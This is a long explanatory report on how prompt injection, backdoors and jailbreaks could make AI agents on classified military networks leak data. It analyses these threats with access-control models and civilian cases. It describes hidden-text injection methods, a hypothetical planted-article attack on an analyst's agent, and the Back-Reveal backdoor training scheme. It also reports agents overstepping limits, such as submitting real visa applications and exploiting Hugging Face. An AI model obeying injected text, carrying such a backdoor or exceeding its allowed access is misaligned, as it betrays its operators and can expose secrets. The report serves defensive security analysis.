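# How hijacked AI agents could leak classified data

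## Secret networks, AI agents and prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, such as search, file access or email, and act on the results. The US military has put language models on networks that hold classified information, and it is now building agents that search its intelligence and operational systems. An agent on a secret network can read secret files, and it may also read text that outsiders wrote, such as a captured document, a forwarded email or a foreign news report. If that text contains hidden instructions and the agent follows them, the agent may leak secrets using the access its operators gave it for ordinary work. Researchers have caused such leaks on civilian systems. There is no public record of one on a classified network, so any claim about secret networks is inferred from the civilian experiments and from what governments have published about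 how those networks work.

### Levels, compartments and security domains

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, classifies American secrets by how much their disclosure could harm national security. Disclosure could cause damage if the information is "confidential", serious damage if it is "secret" and exceptionally grave damage if it is "top secret". A clearance does not give access to everything at its level. Agencies put some material in compartments, often according to the source or programme it came from, and readers need separate approval for the compartment as well as the clearance. Other markings limit a document to readers of certain nationalities.

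A security domain is a network or system that runs at one such combination of level, compartments and markings, under one security policy. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (Adam, 2024), a set of slides from the Pentagon's research and engineering office, lists NIPRNet, SIPRNet and JWICS as examples. NIPRNet carries unclassified work and connects to the internet, SIPRNet carries material up to secret, and JWICS carries top secret. The list also includes the networks on which the United States shares secret material with coalition partners, and the data bus inside a vehicle. Where two domains connect, the more secret one is called the high side and the other the low side.

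Ordinary internet traffic has no route into SIPRNet or JWICS, and journalists often describe both as air-gapped, meaning isolated from outside networks; IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026) is a recent example. But information can still cross, because the Pentagon connects its domains with devices called cross-domain solutions. Adam describes two common types. An access solution lets someone at a high-side desk operate a low-side computer. Keystrokes and mouse movements go down and a picture of the screen comes up, but no files move. A transfer solution, or cross-domain guard, moves data such as email, messages or files in one direction or both, and filters it on the way. There may be a machine at each end instead of a person.

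Adam also describes a standing approval process for connecting these devices to classified Defense Department networks, with a possible separate process for top secret and compartmented networks, so the links are routine at both levels. One benefit he lists is that staff move less data on removable media, which also crosses the gap. SIPRNet and JWICS are better described as networks with a few filtered connections, some of which lead outward.

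### The rule against writing down

David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula, two researchers at the MITRE Corporation, worked out the classic rules for computers that hold secrets at several levels, in reports for the US Air Force from 1973 onwards. They attached a label to every file and every running program. A label has a level and a set of compartments, and one label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its set contains every compartment in the other's. Top secret with compartments A and B dominates secret with A. Secret with A and secret with B are not comparable, since each lacks the other's compartment. The model then has two main rules:

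- No reading up: a program may read a file only if the program's label dominates the file's label.
- No writing down: a program may write to a file only if the file's label dominates the program's label.

If a program *s* reads a file *x* and then writes to a file *y*, then *s* dominates *x* by the first rule and *y* dominates *s* by the second, so *y* dominates *x*. The same argument applies to any chain of programs that pass on one another's output. Information can therefore move only to places at least as restricted as the place it came from.

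The second rule, on writing, at first seems less intuitive than the first, on reading, because it stops an officer logged in at secret from saving even a lunch menu to an unclassified folder. Bell and LaPadula wrote it with programs in mind. The officer has passed a background investigation, and he could leak secrets by talking if he wanted to. The programs he runs have had no comparable vetting, yet they run with his access rights. One might be a Trojan horse, a program that does its advertised job but also, while the officer edits a document, opens a secret file and copies the contents to a file that anybody may read. The reading rule allows all of this, because the officer is entitled to read the secret file. The writing rule blocks the copy without anyone having to inspect the program or guess its purpose.

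Like that Trojan horse, a hijacked agent carries out an outsider's instructions with its user's access rights. The attacker's job is now easier in one respect, because a paragraph of text may be enough to hijack an agent, whereas in the 1970s he had to get his own code onto the machine.

Today's networks are built in a way that mostly enforces the rule. Everything on SIPRNet runs at secret, and a program there can't reach an unclassified folder unless a guard connects it to one. But military work needs some downward traffic, such as orders to units on less secret networks and reports with the sources removed, so Bell and LaPadula exempted "trusted subjects", programs that people have examined and found safe to excuse from the writing rule. Guards and the officials who approve releases now fill that role, so a leak from the high side to the low side has to look like legitimate traffic to them.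 Inside a single domain there may be no such check. An agent that emails a compartmented paragraph to a colleague outside the compartment breaks the rule without the message passing through a guard.

The other gap is that Bell-LaPadula, which is designed to keep secrets in, lets unclassified text flow upward freely. A secret-level program may read an unclassified web page or a foreign email that someone has brought across. This risk was manageable for ordinary software because a guard can look for malicious code and plain text cannot run, but plain text can affect an agent.

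### What goes into the context window

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and produces a likely continuation one token at a time. The longest sequence it can take in is its context window. By itself the model only emits text. An agent is that model plus ordinary software around it, which works in a loop:

1. The software fills the window with the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, and the user's request.
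2. The model produces text. If the text has the form of a tool call (the name of a search tool, say, and a query), the software runs that tool, usually with the user's access rights or with those of a service account.
3. The software adds the result to the window: the documents found, the emails opened, an error message.
4. The model runs again over everything now in the window and produces either another tool call or a final answer.

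If *c* is the content of the context window, the model produces an action *a* that depends on *c*, the tool returns a result *o*, and the next action depends on *c*, *a* and *o* joined together. This arrangement gives the user's request no special status over the tool's result, because both are tokens in one sequence and both shift the probabilities of the next action.

Suppose an analyst asks an agent to summarise the week's reporting on a foreign port. The search returns thirty documents, and in one of them an adversary has planted a request for any AI system that reads it to look up another subject and put the findings in a message. The agent's context window now contains both requests. If the agent then searches for the adversary's subject, the attack has begun to work, and every step uses a permission the analyst really has.

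In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them as if its user had given them. Simon Willison, a British programmer, named the attack in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and a badly coded site runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent way to keep instructions separate from the other text they read.

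Developers put special tokens around each part of the context window to show whether it came from the developer, the user or a tool, and they train the model to give tool results less authority. But the tokens are part of the same sequence as the text they mark, and the model's response to them is learned, so it can fail on wording unlike anything in training. This training makes a hijack less likely, but it doesn't provide the kind of guarantee that the rule against writing to a lower classification level does.

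People also often want an agent to act on instructions it finds in documents, a difficulty that better markers would not remove. A user might reasonably ask it to "deal with the requests in this email" or "set up the server according to the manual". Whether the agent should act on a sentence in a document depends on what the user meant, which the sentence itself may not show. An agent that ignored every instruction in its source material would resist this attack, but it would be useless for much of the work that people buy agents to do.

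### What the Pentagon has deployed

The most widely used system, GenAI.mil, is unclassified. The Pentagon opened it in December 2025 as a website where its staff can use commercial language models, beginning with Google's Gemini. According to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026), versions of ChatGPT and Grok were added on 31 August 2026. The platform runs at Impact Level 5, a Pentagon cloud security level that allows controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive enough to need safeguards but is not classified.

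Pentagon staff can build AI agents on GenAI.mil. The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, promised in *Launch of Agent Designer* that all three million personnel could make custom assistants without writing code. It said these assistants could carry out multi-step tasks, use various data sources and be shared with whole teams for immediate use. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, counted 100,000 agents and more than 1.2 million users in April.

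Later official counts do not fit together well. On 1 May the department reported 1.3 million users and "hundreds of thousands of agents", and in June the Department of War (2026) used the same phrase for agents alongside 1.6 million users. Days later Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, spoke of 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). User numbers have kept rising. In September a top Pentagon official gave the figure reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026).

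Most of these agents are probably less powerful than the word suggests. Google Cloud lists drafting meeting notes and award submissions and breaking a project into a checklist as typical uses. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who complained that GenAI.mil had no programming interface and could not work inside an inbox, and who said "I can't build agents". The official presumably meant agents that act on other systems. An assistant that drafts text for its user to copy has few ways to send data elsewhere, so the official agent totals are a poor measure of how many agents could leak data.

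They also do not cover agents that nobody approved. According to IBTimes UK's account of a WIRED investigation published on 29 October 2026, an Accenture contractor allegedly connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to a Pentagon production system on NIPRNet. The agent reportedly had administrative access for about two months and appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. That website had a known flaw that let attackers inject instructions into coding agents, but there is no public evidence that anyone used it. Accenture said an independent investigation had found the allegations without merit. No one has reported that the system held classified information.

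Language models were on classified networks before GenAI.mil existed. Anthropic's Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, which the contractor Palantir runs as a platform for intelligence and targeting data. According to a BBC report in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, Anthropic was the first advanced AI company to deploy its tools in agencies that do classified work. After a dispute over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk and began to replace its models. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge, told reporters in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other vendors. In October, a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department no longer used Anthropic's products.

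The replacements come largely from agreements that the Pentagon announced on 1 May 2026. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies that are to deploy their systems at Impact Levels 6 and 7: SpaceX (which now includes xAI, the maker of Grok), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI on classified* (2026) explains that Level 6 covers information up to secret. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified* (2026) calls Level 7 a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. Some companies had contracts that day while others were still settling terms, and the Pentagon did not say when their models would be available.

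Those agreements concern models and computing. The clearest official account of agents near secret data came in June, in the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Agent Network's agents "continuously scan defense intelligence and operational systems" and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. Commanders still make every decision about targets. The announcement gives no classification level, though intelligence for targeting is usually classified secret or above. It also does not describe which tools the agents can call or whether any of those tools can send data out of the network, which would determine whether a hijacked agent could leak anything.

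GenAI.mil may also move to classified networks. Under the January strategy, described in the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, the platform would run at Level 5 "and above", and Stanley said in the summer that the department was looking at higher classification levels. Edwards also wrote that the platform already hosts models at Levels 6 and 7, but this is probably a confusion with the May agreements, since a later Military Times article described GenAI.mil as a Level 5 platform separate from the classified work.

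*Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reported on 7 October 2026 that AI will help run the department's classification processes in a pilot. Bell and LaPadula's rules, and the guards that now stand in for them, depend on correct labels. If the pilot also lets a model assign or lower a marking, attackers could use hostile text in a document to change how it is protected.

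The department has not made public how it tests any of this against hostile input. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in July that it had told Congress almost nothing about the May contracts beyond the phrase "lawful operational use". In her letter, Warren (2026) asked the defense secretary ten questions about contract terms, surveillance, autonomous weapons and the accuracy of the models, but none about what happens when a model reads something an adversary wrote.

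## The lethal trifecta on a classified network

A hijacked agent can leak only the data it can reach, and only if it has some way to pass that data on. Simon Willison combined these two conditions with a third, that the agent reads text an outsider could have written, and in June 2025 he named the combination the lethal trifecta. He was writing about commercial products, and classified networks differ from them in ways that affect each part of his argument.

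### Willison's three conditions

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving one agent all of the following:

- Access to private data, which is often why people give an agent tools at all.
- Exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images could reach the model.
- The ability to communicate externally "in a way that could be used to steal your data".

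If an agent has all three, he argues, an attacker can easily trick it into collecting the private data and sending it out. Any tool that makes web requests meets the communication condition, even if the agent has no email tool, because a request can carry data to whoever runs the server. Loading an image or showing the user a link to click can leak data in the same way. A single tool may meet all three conditions. GitHub's official connector for AI agents, for example, could read reports that anyone can file on a public project, open private code, and publish changes containing that code.

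Willison's argument can be set out as four premises:

1. The agent can read data that an attacker wants.
2. The attacker can get his own text into the agent's context window.
3. The agent can put data somewhere the attacker can read it.
4. The model sometimes follows the attacker's text.

If all four conditions hold, the attacker sometimes gets the data. Whoever sets up the agent decides what it can read and where it can write, but has little control over whether the model follows hostile text. Anthropic claimed in August 2026 to have largely solved that problem for its coding agent. Willison replied in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a running collection of his notes, that he wanted more independent confirmation.

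Vendors also sell filters that they say catch 95% of attacks, which Willison calls a failing grade in web security because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, since a filter that stops one wording will often stop similar ones. Someone attacking a secret network would also see few results, and so learn little from failures. But they could practise on much the same models, because Vincent reported that the Pentagon uses commercial ones in its classified systems.

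Willison concludes that the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three conditions. He usually recommends restricting the ways data can leave, because this reduces the agent's usefulness the least.

### Meta's Rule of Two

In October 2025 Meta turned the warning into a design rule. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent no more than two of these properties within a session, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection:

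- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

If a job needs all three without a fresh context window, Meta says the agent should not work autonomously. Instead, a person should approve its actions, or the developer should supply another reliable check. The name of Meta's rule comes from a 2019 rule for Google's Chromium browser. In *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison says Chromium's developers may combine at most two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

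The third condition in Meta's Rule of Two is wider than the one in Willison's trifecta, because it also covers actions that change state without sending private data to anyone, such as deleting a record or making a payment. Willison (2025) welcomed this in *New prompt injection papers*, because the trifecta deals only with data theft and a hijacked agent can do other damage. But he soon pointed out on the forum Hacker News, posting as simonw (2025), that Meta's diagram marked an agent with [A] and [C] as safe, although an agent that reads hostile text and changes things can do harm without seeing any private data.

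Meta's wider wording also covers some leaks that involve no external communication in the ordinary sense. For example, a note that an agent saves in a shared folder may be a leak if the wrong people can open the folder. Meta's test is easier to apply than Willison's because a designer only has to ask whether the agent writes anything, without working out who can read it. But Meta's test covers nearly every agent that does more than answer questions, so in practice many agents would need a person to approve their actions.

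The words "within a session" leave a gap. Meta treats a new session as a clean start because its context window is empty. But an agent that can write to a file may save hostile text there, and a later session may read it.

Meta allows an agent to change configuration during a session. It might start with internet access and no private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This works for an analyst who only wants answers, but not for one who wants to send a report to someone else afterwards, because the agent can no longer send anything by then.

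### Secrets within reach

An agent on a secret network presumably holds data worth stealing, because that data is the reason for putting an agent there. Agent Network's agents scan defence intelligence systems. According to Vincent, users of the Maven Smart System now work with versions of ChatGPT and Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) quotes Emil Michael as saying that Google's agents would start on unclassified networks "and then we'll get to classified and top secret".

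What an agent can read depends on whose access rights it uses. If it runs with the analyst's rights, it can open everything she is entitled to open, including thousands of reports she would never have looked at. If it runs with a service account, it may reach files that she can't. Willison describes such a case, in which the security firm General Analysis examined a connector that let coding agents work with databases hosted by Supabase. The agent used a privileged account that bypassed the rules on which rows each user could see. On a classified network, an agent set up this way could cross compartments even without an attacker.

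### Text that an adversary wrote

Intelligence analysts read foreign news and social media, intercepted messages, captured documents, reports from partner governments and email from less secret networks. An adversary could have written any of these or tampered with them on the way. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, argues that the United States is particularly vulnerable to the corruption of data used to train military models because it relies on open-source, commercial or foreign-derived datasets. The same reliance can also expose a finished model to hostile text.

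The usual objection, that staff vet material before it enters a secret network, is a good one for some systems. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a chatbot for Army recruiters that draws on a curated collection of approved procedures and guidance. An outsider would find it hard to get text into that collection. An intelligence agent that read only approved American manuals would be about as safe, but it would be of little use.

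Vetting is also meant to catch problems other than text that could hijack an AI agent. Software scans incoming files for malicious code, and analysts judge whether a document is authentic and whether its author is well informed. A captured order from an enemy headquarters passes both of the analysts' tests. It is valuable because an adversary wrote it, so no one would want a reviewer to rewrite it before the analyst saw it.

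A reviewer who looks for hidden instructions may still miss them. Abi Raghuram showed that a PDF with white text on a white background could make an agent in Notion, a note-taking product, leak a customer list. The security firm PromptArmor did something similar to a Google coding tool, using a web page with instructions in one-pixel type. Ayush Paul built a site that showed its hostile text only to visitors that identified themselves as Anthropic's web-reading tool. A reviewer who opened that site in a browser would have seen nothing wrong, but one who read the copy an agent had saved might have found the text.

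Moving text to a more secure place doesn't remove malicious instructions from it. In its help page for Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing requests, OpenAI warns that cached web content or an uploaded file could contain a prompt injection. Moving text can also obscure where it came from. Zenity Labs demonstrated an attack on companies that automatically turn customers' support emails into tickets in Jira, a tool for tracking work. A developer's agent then reads the ticket as an internal record, although a stranger wrote it. Similarly, when reports are copied from the internet to a secret network, a foreign website's claim could become an entry in a government database.

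The strongest part of the objection is that only selected material reaches the classified network. An attacker can't be sure that his article will be selected or that an agent will ever open it. But he can publish many articles on subjects he knows analysts follow.

### Who counts as outside

A hijacked agent on an isolated network might seem to have nowhere to send data. In Marine Corps Times, an expert named Caspi, who is not an Army contractor, made a similar point about Ask Sage, a generative AI platform that the Army uses. He compared a successful injection there to an insider stuck in a room, unable to leave or carry sensitive information out.

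Isolating a classified network from the internet blocks some attacks on AI agents, including the kind that researchers have demonstrated most often. In most of the public cases, the agent sent data to a web address that the attacker controlled, and that request would fail on a network with no route to the internet.

But a secret network can hold data that some of its own users may not see, and the rule against writing down defines "outside" more exactly. Suppose an agent has read files with labels *L*₁ to *Lₙ*. Its context window now holds material from all of them, so the window needs a label *W* that dominates every one, with the highest level among them and every compartment any of them carries. A folder, inbox or network with label *P* is outside for that agent if *P* does not dominate *W*.

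If the agent has read one file marked top secret with compartment A and another marked secret with compartment B, *W* is top secret with A and B. A top-secret folder for compartment A alone is then outside, even though it is on the same machine. The folder was inside until the agent opened the second file. A marking that limits a document to American readers works like a compartment that no foreign reader holds.

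On this definition, an agent on a secret network may have several kinds of outsider within reach:

- **Lower networks.** Guards and removable media both carry some data down.
- **Coalition partners.** Allied officers on the shared networks have clearances but may not read American-only reports. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, lists coalition partners among those who will need access to AI in classified environments, and among the places an agent may call. That is a trade article's view of what is coming, and it does not establish that agents have such links today.
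- **Other compartments.** Two teams on one network may have approval for different programmes, and a shared database may serve both.
- **Less-cleared readers on the same network.** A technician may meet the minimum requirement for an account without being entitled to most of what the network holds. Anything an agent posts to a general folder or a large mailing list may reach him.

The Supabase case shows an exit of this kind in civilian software. In the scenario General Analysis described, a customer files a support ticket with hidden instructions, and a developer's agent reads it. The agent then copies secret access tokens from a private table into the ticket, where the customer can read them the same way they read ordinary replies.

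A leak to one of these readers violates the rules on classified information whether or not an enemy benefits, because the reader isn't entitled to see the data. An adversary gains something only if he has access to wherever the data went, for example through a spy in a partner's military or a compromised account on a low-side network.

In the civilian cases, an attacker can simply set up a website and wait. An attack on a secret network needs both a way to get text in and someone who can read what the agent leaks, and few attackers have both. Foreign intelligence services are the most likely to, and they also have the most use for the secrets.

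### An analyst's agent

In a hypothetical example, an American analyst on a secret network follows events at a foreign port. Her agent has three tools. One searches a library of open-source reports, such as news articles and shipping notices, that staff copy from the internet to the secret network. Another searches the secret reports she is cleared to read, some of which are for American readers only. The third drafts a weekly summary and queues it for release to a coalition network. She reads each draft before she approves it, and a cross-domain guard filters it on the way out.

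An adversary who expects American interest in the port publishes an article about it, with hidden text instructing AI systems to find out how foreign governments learn about the port authority's plans. Staff copy the article onto the classified network with the rest of the week's news. When the analyst asks for her summary, the agent's search returns the article. If the agent follows the hidden instructions, it searches the secret reports and finds an American-only one based on a source inside the port authority. It then includes a detail from that report in the draft.

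The analyst sees a true and relevant sentence about the port. If she approves it and the guard finds nothing it is set to stop, the sentence reaches the coalition network. If the adversary can read the summary there, he learns that someone in the port authority is passing on information.

The chance that one such attempt succeeds is a product:

*P* = *P*(copied up) × *P*(retrieved) × *P*(followed) × *P*(approved and passed) × *P*(read by the adversary)

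Each factor is the chance of one step given that the earlier steps have happened. Civilian experiments mostly measure whether the agent follows the text. The other factors depend on how staff choose material, how carefully people review drafts, how the guard works and who has penetrated the coalition network. If any one factor is low, a single attempt is unlikely to succeed, but the adversary can try again by publishing a new article every week.

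| Tool | Condition it meets | What removing it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Search of open-source reports | Untrusted content | Planted web articles no longer reach the agent by this route. The summary loses public reporting. |
| Search of secret holdings | Private data, and some untrusted content | A hijacked agent has little to steal. The summary becomes a digest of the news. |
| Drafting for release | External communication | The agent's text goes no further than the analyst. She must write the release herself. |

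The secret holdings count as untrusted content as well as private data because they may contain captured documents, intercepted messages and partners' reports. If the Pentagon removed only the open-source library, the agent would still have the whole trifecta.

This agent has [A], [B] and [C] in one session, so Meta's rule requires someone to supervise it. The analyst does, so the design complies. Meta notes that a compliant design can still fail, for example when a user blindly confirms a warning. Anthropic tested how well people supervise agents in software work by slipping one clearly dangerous command into the permission requests shown to 1,053 paid testers. Only 13.6% refused it. An analyst reviewing a release may well be more careful than a programmer clicking through prompts, but her sentence about the port looks harmless, unlike the testers' command.

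### Chatbots without tools and agents with only internal email

A chatbot with no tools can still meet two of the three conditions. An analyst who pastes in a foreign article and a secret report for comparison has supplied both the untrusted content and the private data. But the answer goes only to her screen, as long as the chat window doesn't load images or links by itself, so the trifecta is incomplete. The chatbot can reveal only what she gave it.

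The Army's CamoGPT may be close to this case. The Special Operations Association of America's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier* notes that it can process classified information on SIPRNet but cannot access the web. The remaining way for data to leave is through an analyst who pastes the chatbot's answer into a report for a partner.

An agent that can only email people inside its own domain can still leak classified data if some recipients lack access to a compartment it has read from. Emailing those recipients counts as external communication.

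Even an agent's message to its own user may be unsafe. Willison describes how Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email a user's inbox without asking for approval, presumably because the recipient seemed harmless. The emails could include images from outside websites, so opening one could send data to an attacker. On a secret network, the request for the image would not reach the internet, but the email could still cause harm because people forward messages and other agents read them.

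The recipient may have his own agent that reads his incoming mail and can submit drafts for release. The first agent reads hostile text and secret files but can't send anything out of the domain. The second has a way out, and it may treat the first agent's email as an ordinary message from a colleague. If that email carries hostile instructions, the two agents together have the whole trifecta even if neither has it alone. A check for the three conditions therefore has to cover every agent that passes text to another, even if the agents belong to different offices.

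### Secrets made from harmless facts

Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the standards for classification and that the items don't reveal separately. In the dispute over the Accenture contractor, IBTimes UK reports that Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker, gave a similar warning about the data on the unclassified network: details that seem unclassified can reveal something that would be classified when considered together.

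Agents are good at combining information in this way. MeriTalk reports a hypothetical example from Garrett Lee, who sells security products to governments for Broadcom. A military organisation gives an AI system its maintenance schedules, supply records, equipment readiness data and deployment information, all properly protected. Someone then asks which units are most likely to have readiness problems in the next 60 days. The answer is an assessment of the force's weak points, which none of the source documents contained.

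The label rule above doesn't account for compilation, where files that are unclassified individually reveal something classified together. The label *W* is the lowest one that dominates the label of every file the agent has read, so a window full of unclassified files is labeled unclassified, even though the conclusion the agent draws from them may deserve a secret label. Officials can't label every combination in advance, because a thousand documents make 499,500 pairs, and many more groups of three or more.

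A hijacked agent could therefore produce a secret on an unclassified network without opening a classified file. The attacker might ask for a conclusion and leave the agent to find the documents. The analyst's weekly summary could also reveal a secret this way. One sentence might mention a delayed dredging contract, another a change of manager and a third the date of a closed meeting. Partners may be allowed to know each of these facts, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time would pass them all. Together they might show that the Americans have a source who attended the meeting.

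A hijacked agent gives an adversary little if every fact is already public, because he can collect the facts and ask his own model to combine them. It gives him much more when the facts are scattered through internal systems that he can't search, such as the maintenance and supply records in Lee's example.

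## What hijacking an agent means, and how often it works

The adversary in the port example has no account on the analyst's network and no clearance. The analyst is allowed to run every search that exposes the secret report, and the agent runs those searches with her access rights. Programmers encountered this problem in ordinary software long before AI agents existed, and they call a program in the agent's position a "confused deputy".

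### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a firm that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Its customers used a compiler, a program that turns the code people write into code a machine can run. A customer could name a file for the compiler to write debugging notes to. The compiler also kept statistics on which language features people used. It stored them in a file in Tymshare's system directory, so Tymshare's engineers allowed it to write to any file in that directory.

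Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write the debugging notes. The customer wasn't allowed to write to that file, but the compiler was, so the operating system let the notes overwrite the billing records.

Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the customer's permissions for the customer's files and Tymshare's permission for the statistics file, and its programmers had no way to specify which one a particular write should use. Their code was correct when they wrote it but became dangerous when Tymshare added the extra permission. Someone would have had to check every place where the compiler wrote a file to notice the danger.

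The obvious fixes had problems. If the compiler refused every file name in the system directory, it would block people with legitimate work there. If it refused only the billing file, the directory's other sensitive files would stay exposed. Tymshare's engineers let programs choose between their two authorities for each request, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred a design in which programs hold capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could give it one for the billing file only if the customer already had access to that file.

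An AI agent is in much the same position as the compiler. It works with the analyst's permissions, and its context window may contain requests from anyone whose text reaches it. An outsider hijacks the agent when his text makes it use its user's access for something the user did not want. Semgrep, which sells code-checking tools, applied Hardy's analysis to AI agents in *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) and predicted that they would "proliferate confusable deputies at superhuman rates".

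The agent is harder to protect than the compiler. Tymshare's customer had to know the name of the billing file and enter it in the one place meant for file names. The adversary in the port example doesn't know that the secret report exists. He describes a subject, and the agent finds the report. Capabilities would also help less here, because the analyst has good reason to give her agent access to both the secret reports and the release queue, which is all the access an attacker needs.

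*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, gives the first formal definition of a program free of such attacks. It relates this definition to information-flow integrity, a family of rules that stop untrusted input from influencing trusted actions. These rules mirror Bell and LaPadula's, which stop secrets from reaching less restricted places. An agent that reads a foreign article and then chooses its next search breaks a strict integrity rule even if the article is harmless, because the article's text has influenced the choice.

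### Leaks with other causes

The word "causes" is the hard part of the definition. An agent may leak data for a reason unrelated to the hostile text in its context window, or leak when the window contains no outsider's text at all.

In a jailbreak, the user manipulates the model into doing something its developer trained it to refuse. According to Campus Technology's *Cyber Espionage Campaign Exploits Claude Code Tool to Infiltrate Global Targets* (2025), Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial firms and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them. Its members chose the targets themselves, then jailbroke Claude Code. The attackers were Claude Code's users, so this was not a hijacking. The evidence of a jailbreak is in the user's own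 messages. On a secret network, anyone who can type those messages has an account and a clearance, so a user who jailbreaks a model there is a malicious insider.

Insiders can steal data without an AI agent. Security Management's *Treasury Cancels Contracts* describes how Littlejohn, a Booz Allen contractor at the US tax agency from 2018 to 2020, stole a high-ranking official's tax records. He used broad search terms to hide what he was after, saved the records on personal devices, including an iPod, and contacted a news organisation. The searches, the devices and the contact are all evidence of his intent. An insider with an agent might leave less evidence, because he could make one bland request and let the agent do the searching. He could also plant hostile text in a document, ask the agent to read it and blame a foreign power for the leak. Investigators would then have to find out who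 put the document on the network.

Unlike malware, which is code that a machine executes, a planted instruction does nothing until a model reads it. But it can lead to malware if the hijacked agent writes software. The Pentagon often tests tools on NIPRNet before moving them to its classified networks, according to The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* (2026). Jake Williams, the former NSA hacker, warned that code written by an agent could behave normally on NIPRNet and do something malicious on SIPRNet. The hijacking would be over by then, and investigators on SIPRNet would find only the malicious program.

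An agent can also overstep without any attacker. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code nella rete del Pentagono per due mesi, Accenture nega* describes tests in which Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The practice copy didn't work, so the model went to the State Department's real site. Anthropic's agents submitted twenty incomplete visa applications there between May and August. The State Department processed none of them and said its systems were not compromised. Anthropic said its agents may look for another route when they are blocked, especially if their instructions are ambiguous.

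The July attack on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, went much further. Nextgov's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent deliberately exploited the site's systems to achieve its assigned goal, although OpenAI had not told it to attack the company. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said a similar incident in the federal government could begin with authorised security testing. An agent that oversteps in this way can do as much damage as a confused deputy, though it is not one in Hardy's sense, since no one without authority benefits from its access.

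People also leak credentials without any AI agent involved. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported in May that a CISA contractor had kept a public code repository that exposed the keys to several highly privileged government cloud accounts. So when a government password turns up on an outside website, negligence is one of the likelier explanations.

### A backdoor trained into the model

An attacker can also tamper with the model before anyone installs it. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) considered an attacker who adapts a freely available model for a group of users, such as people who care for Alzheimer's patients, and publishes it for them to download. They named the attack Back-Reveal and built such models to test how reliably a hidden behaviour would work and whether users could spot it.

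Zhang and Pei started from three open models of 7, 12 and 20 billion parameters. For each trigger, a combination of one to five ordinary words from the users' field, they added 2,500 training examples. If a question contained all the trigger words, the model was supposed to look up what it had stored about the user, send this to the attacker in a request that looked like a search, and still answer the question helpfully. They ran everything in a sandbox with invented users.

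The models attempted the leak on 94% to 99% of triggered questions, depending on the model, the field and the length of the trigger. With triggers of two or more words, they attempted it on at most 0.3% of ordinary questions. Their scores on a general test of quality fell by less than 1%, and their visible answers gave almost no sign of the leak. A buyer who tested such a model on normal work would probably approve it.

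Back-Reveal would be hard to carry out on a secret network. The Pentagon contracts with named vendors rather than downloading a stranger's model, and a request to the attacker's server would fail without a route to the internet. Zhang and Pei also say that hosted services with strict lists of permitted connections are less exposed. The experiment still matters to investigators because a backdoored agent can leak data even when its context window contains no hostile instruction.

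### Evidence after a leak

Suppose that a sentence from a secret report turns up on a coalition network and an agent wrote it. The evidence would differ with the cause:

| Cause | Source of the instruction | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | Text from an outsider, in a document, web page or tool result | The text entered the window before the leak, and the agent rarely leaks in replays without it |
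| Jailbreak | The user's messages | Wording meant to get round the model's refusals, sent from the user's account |
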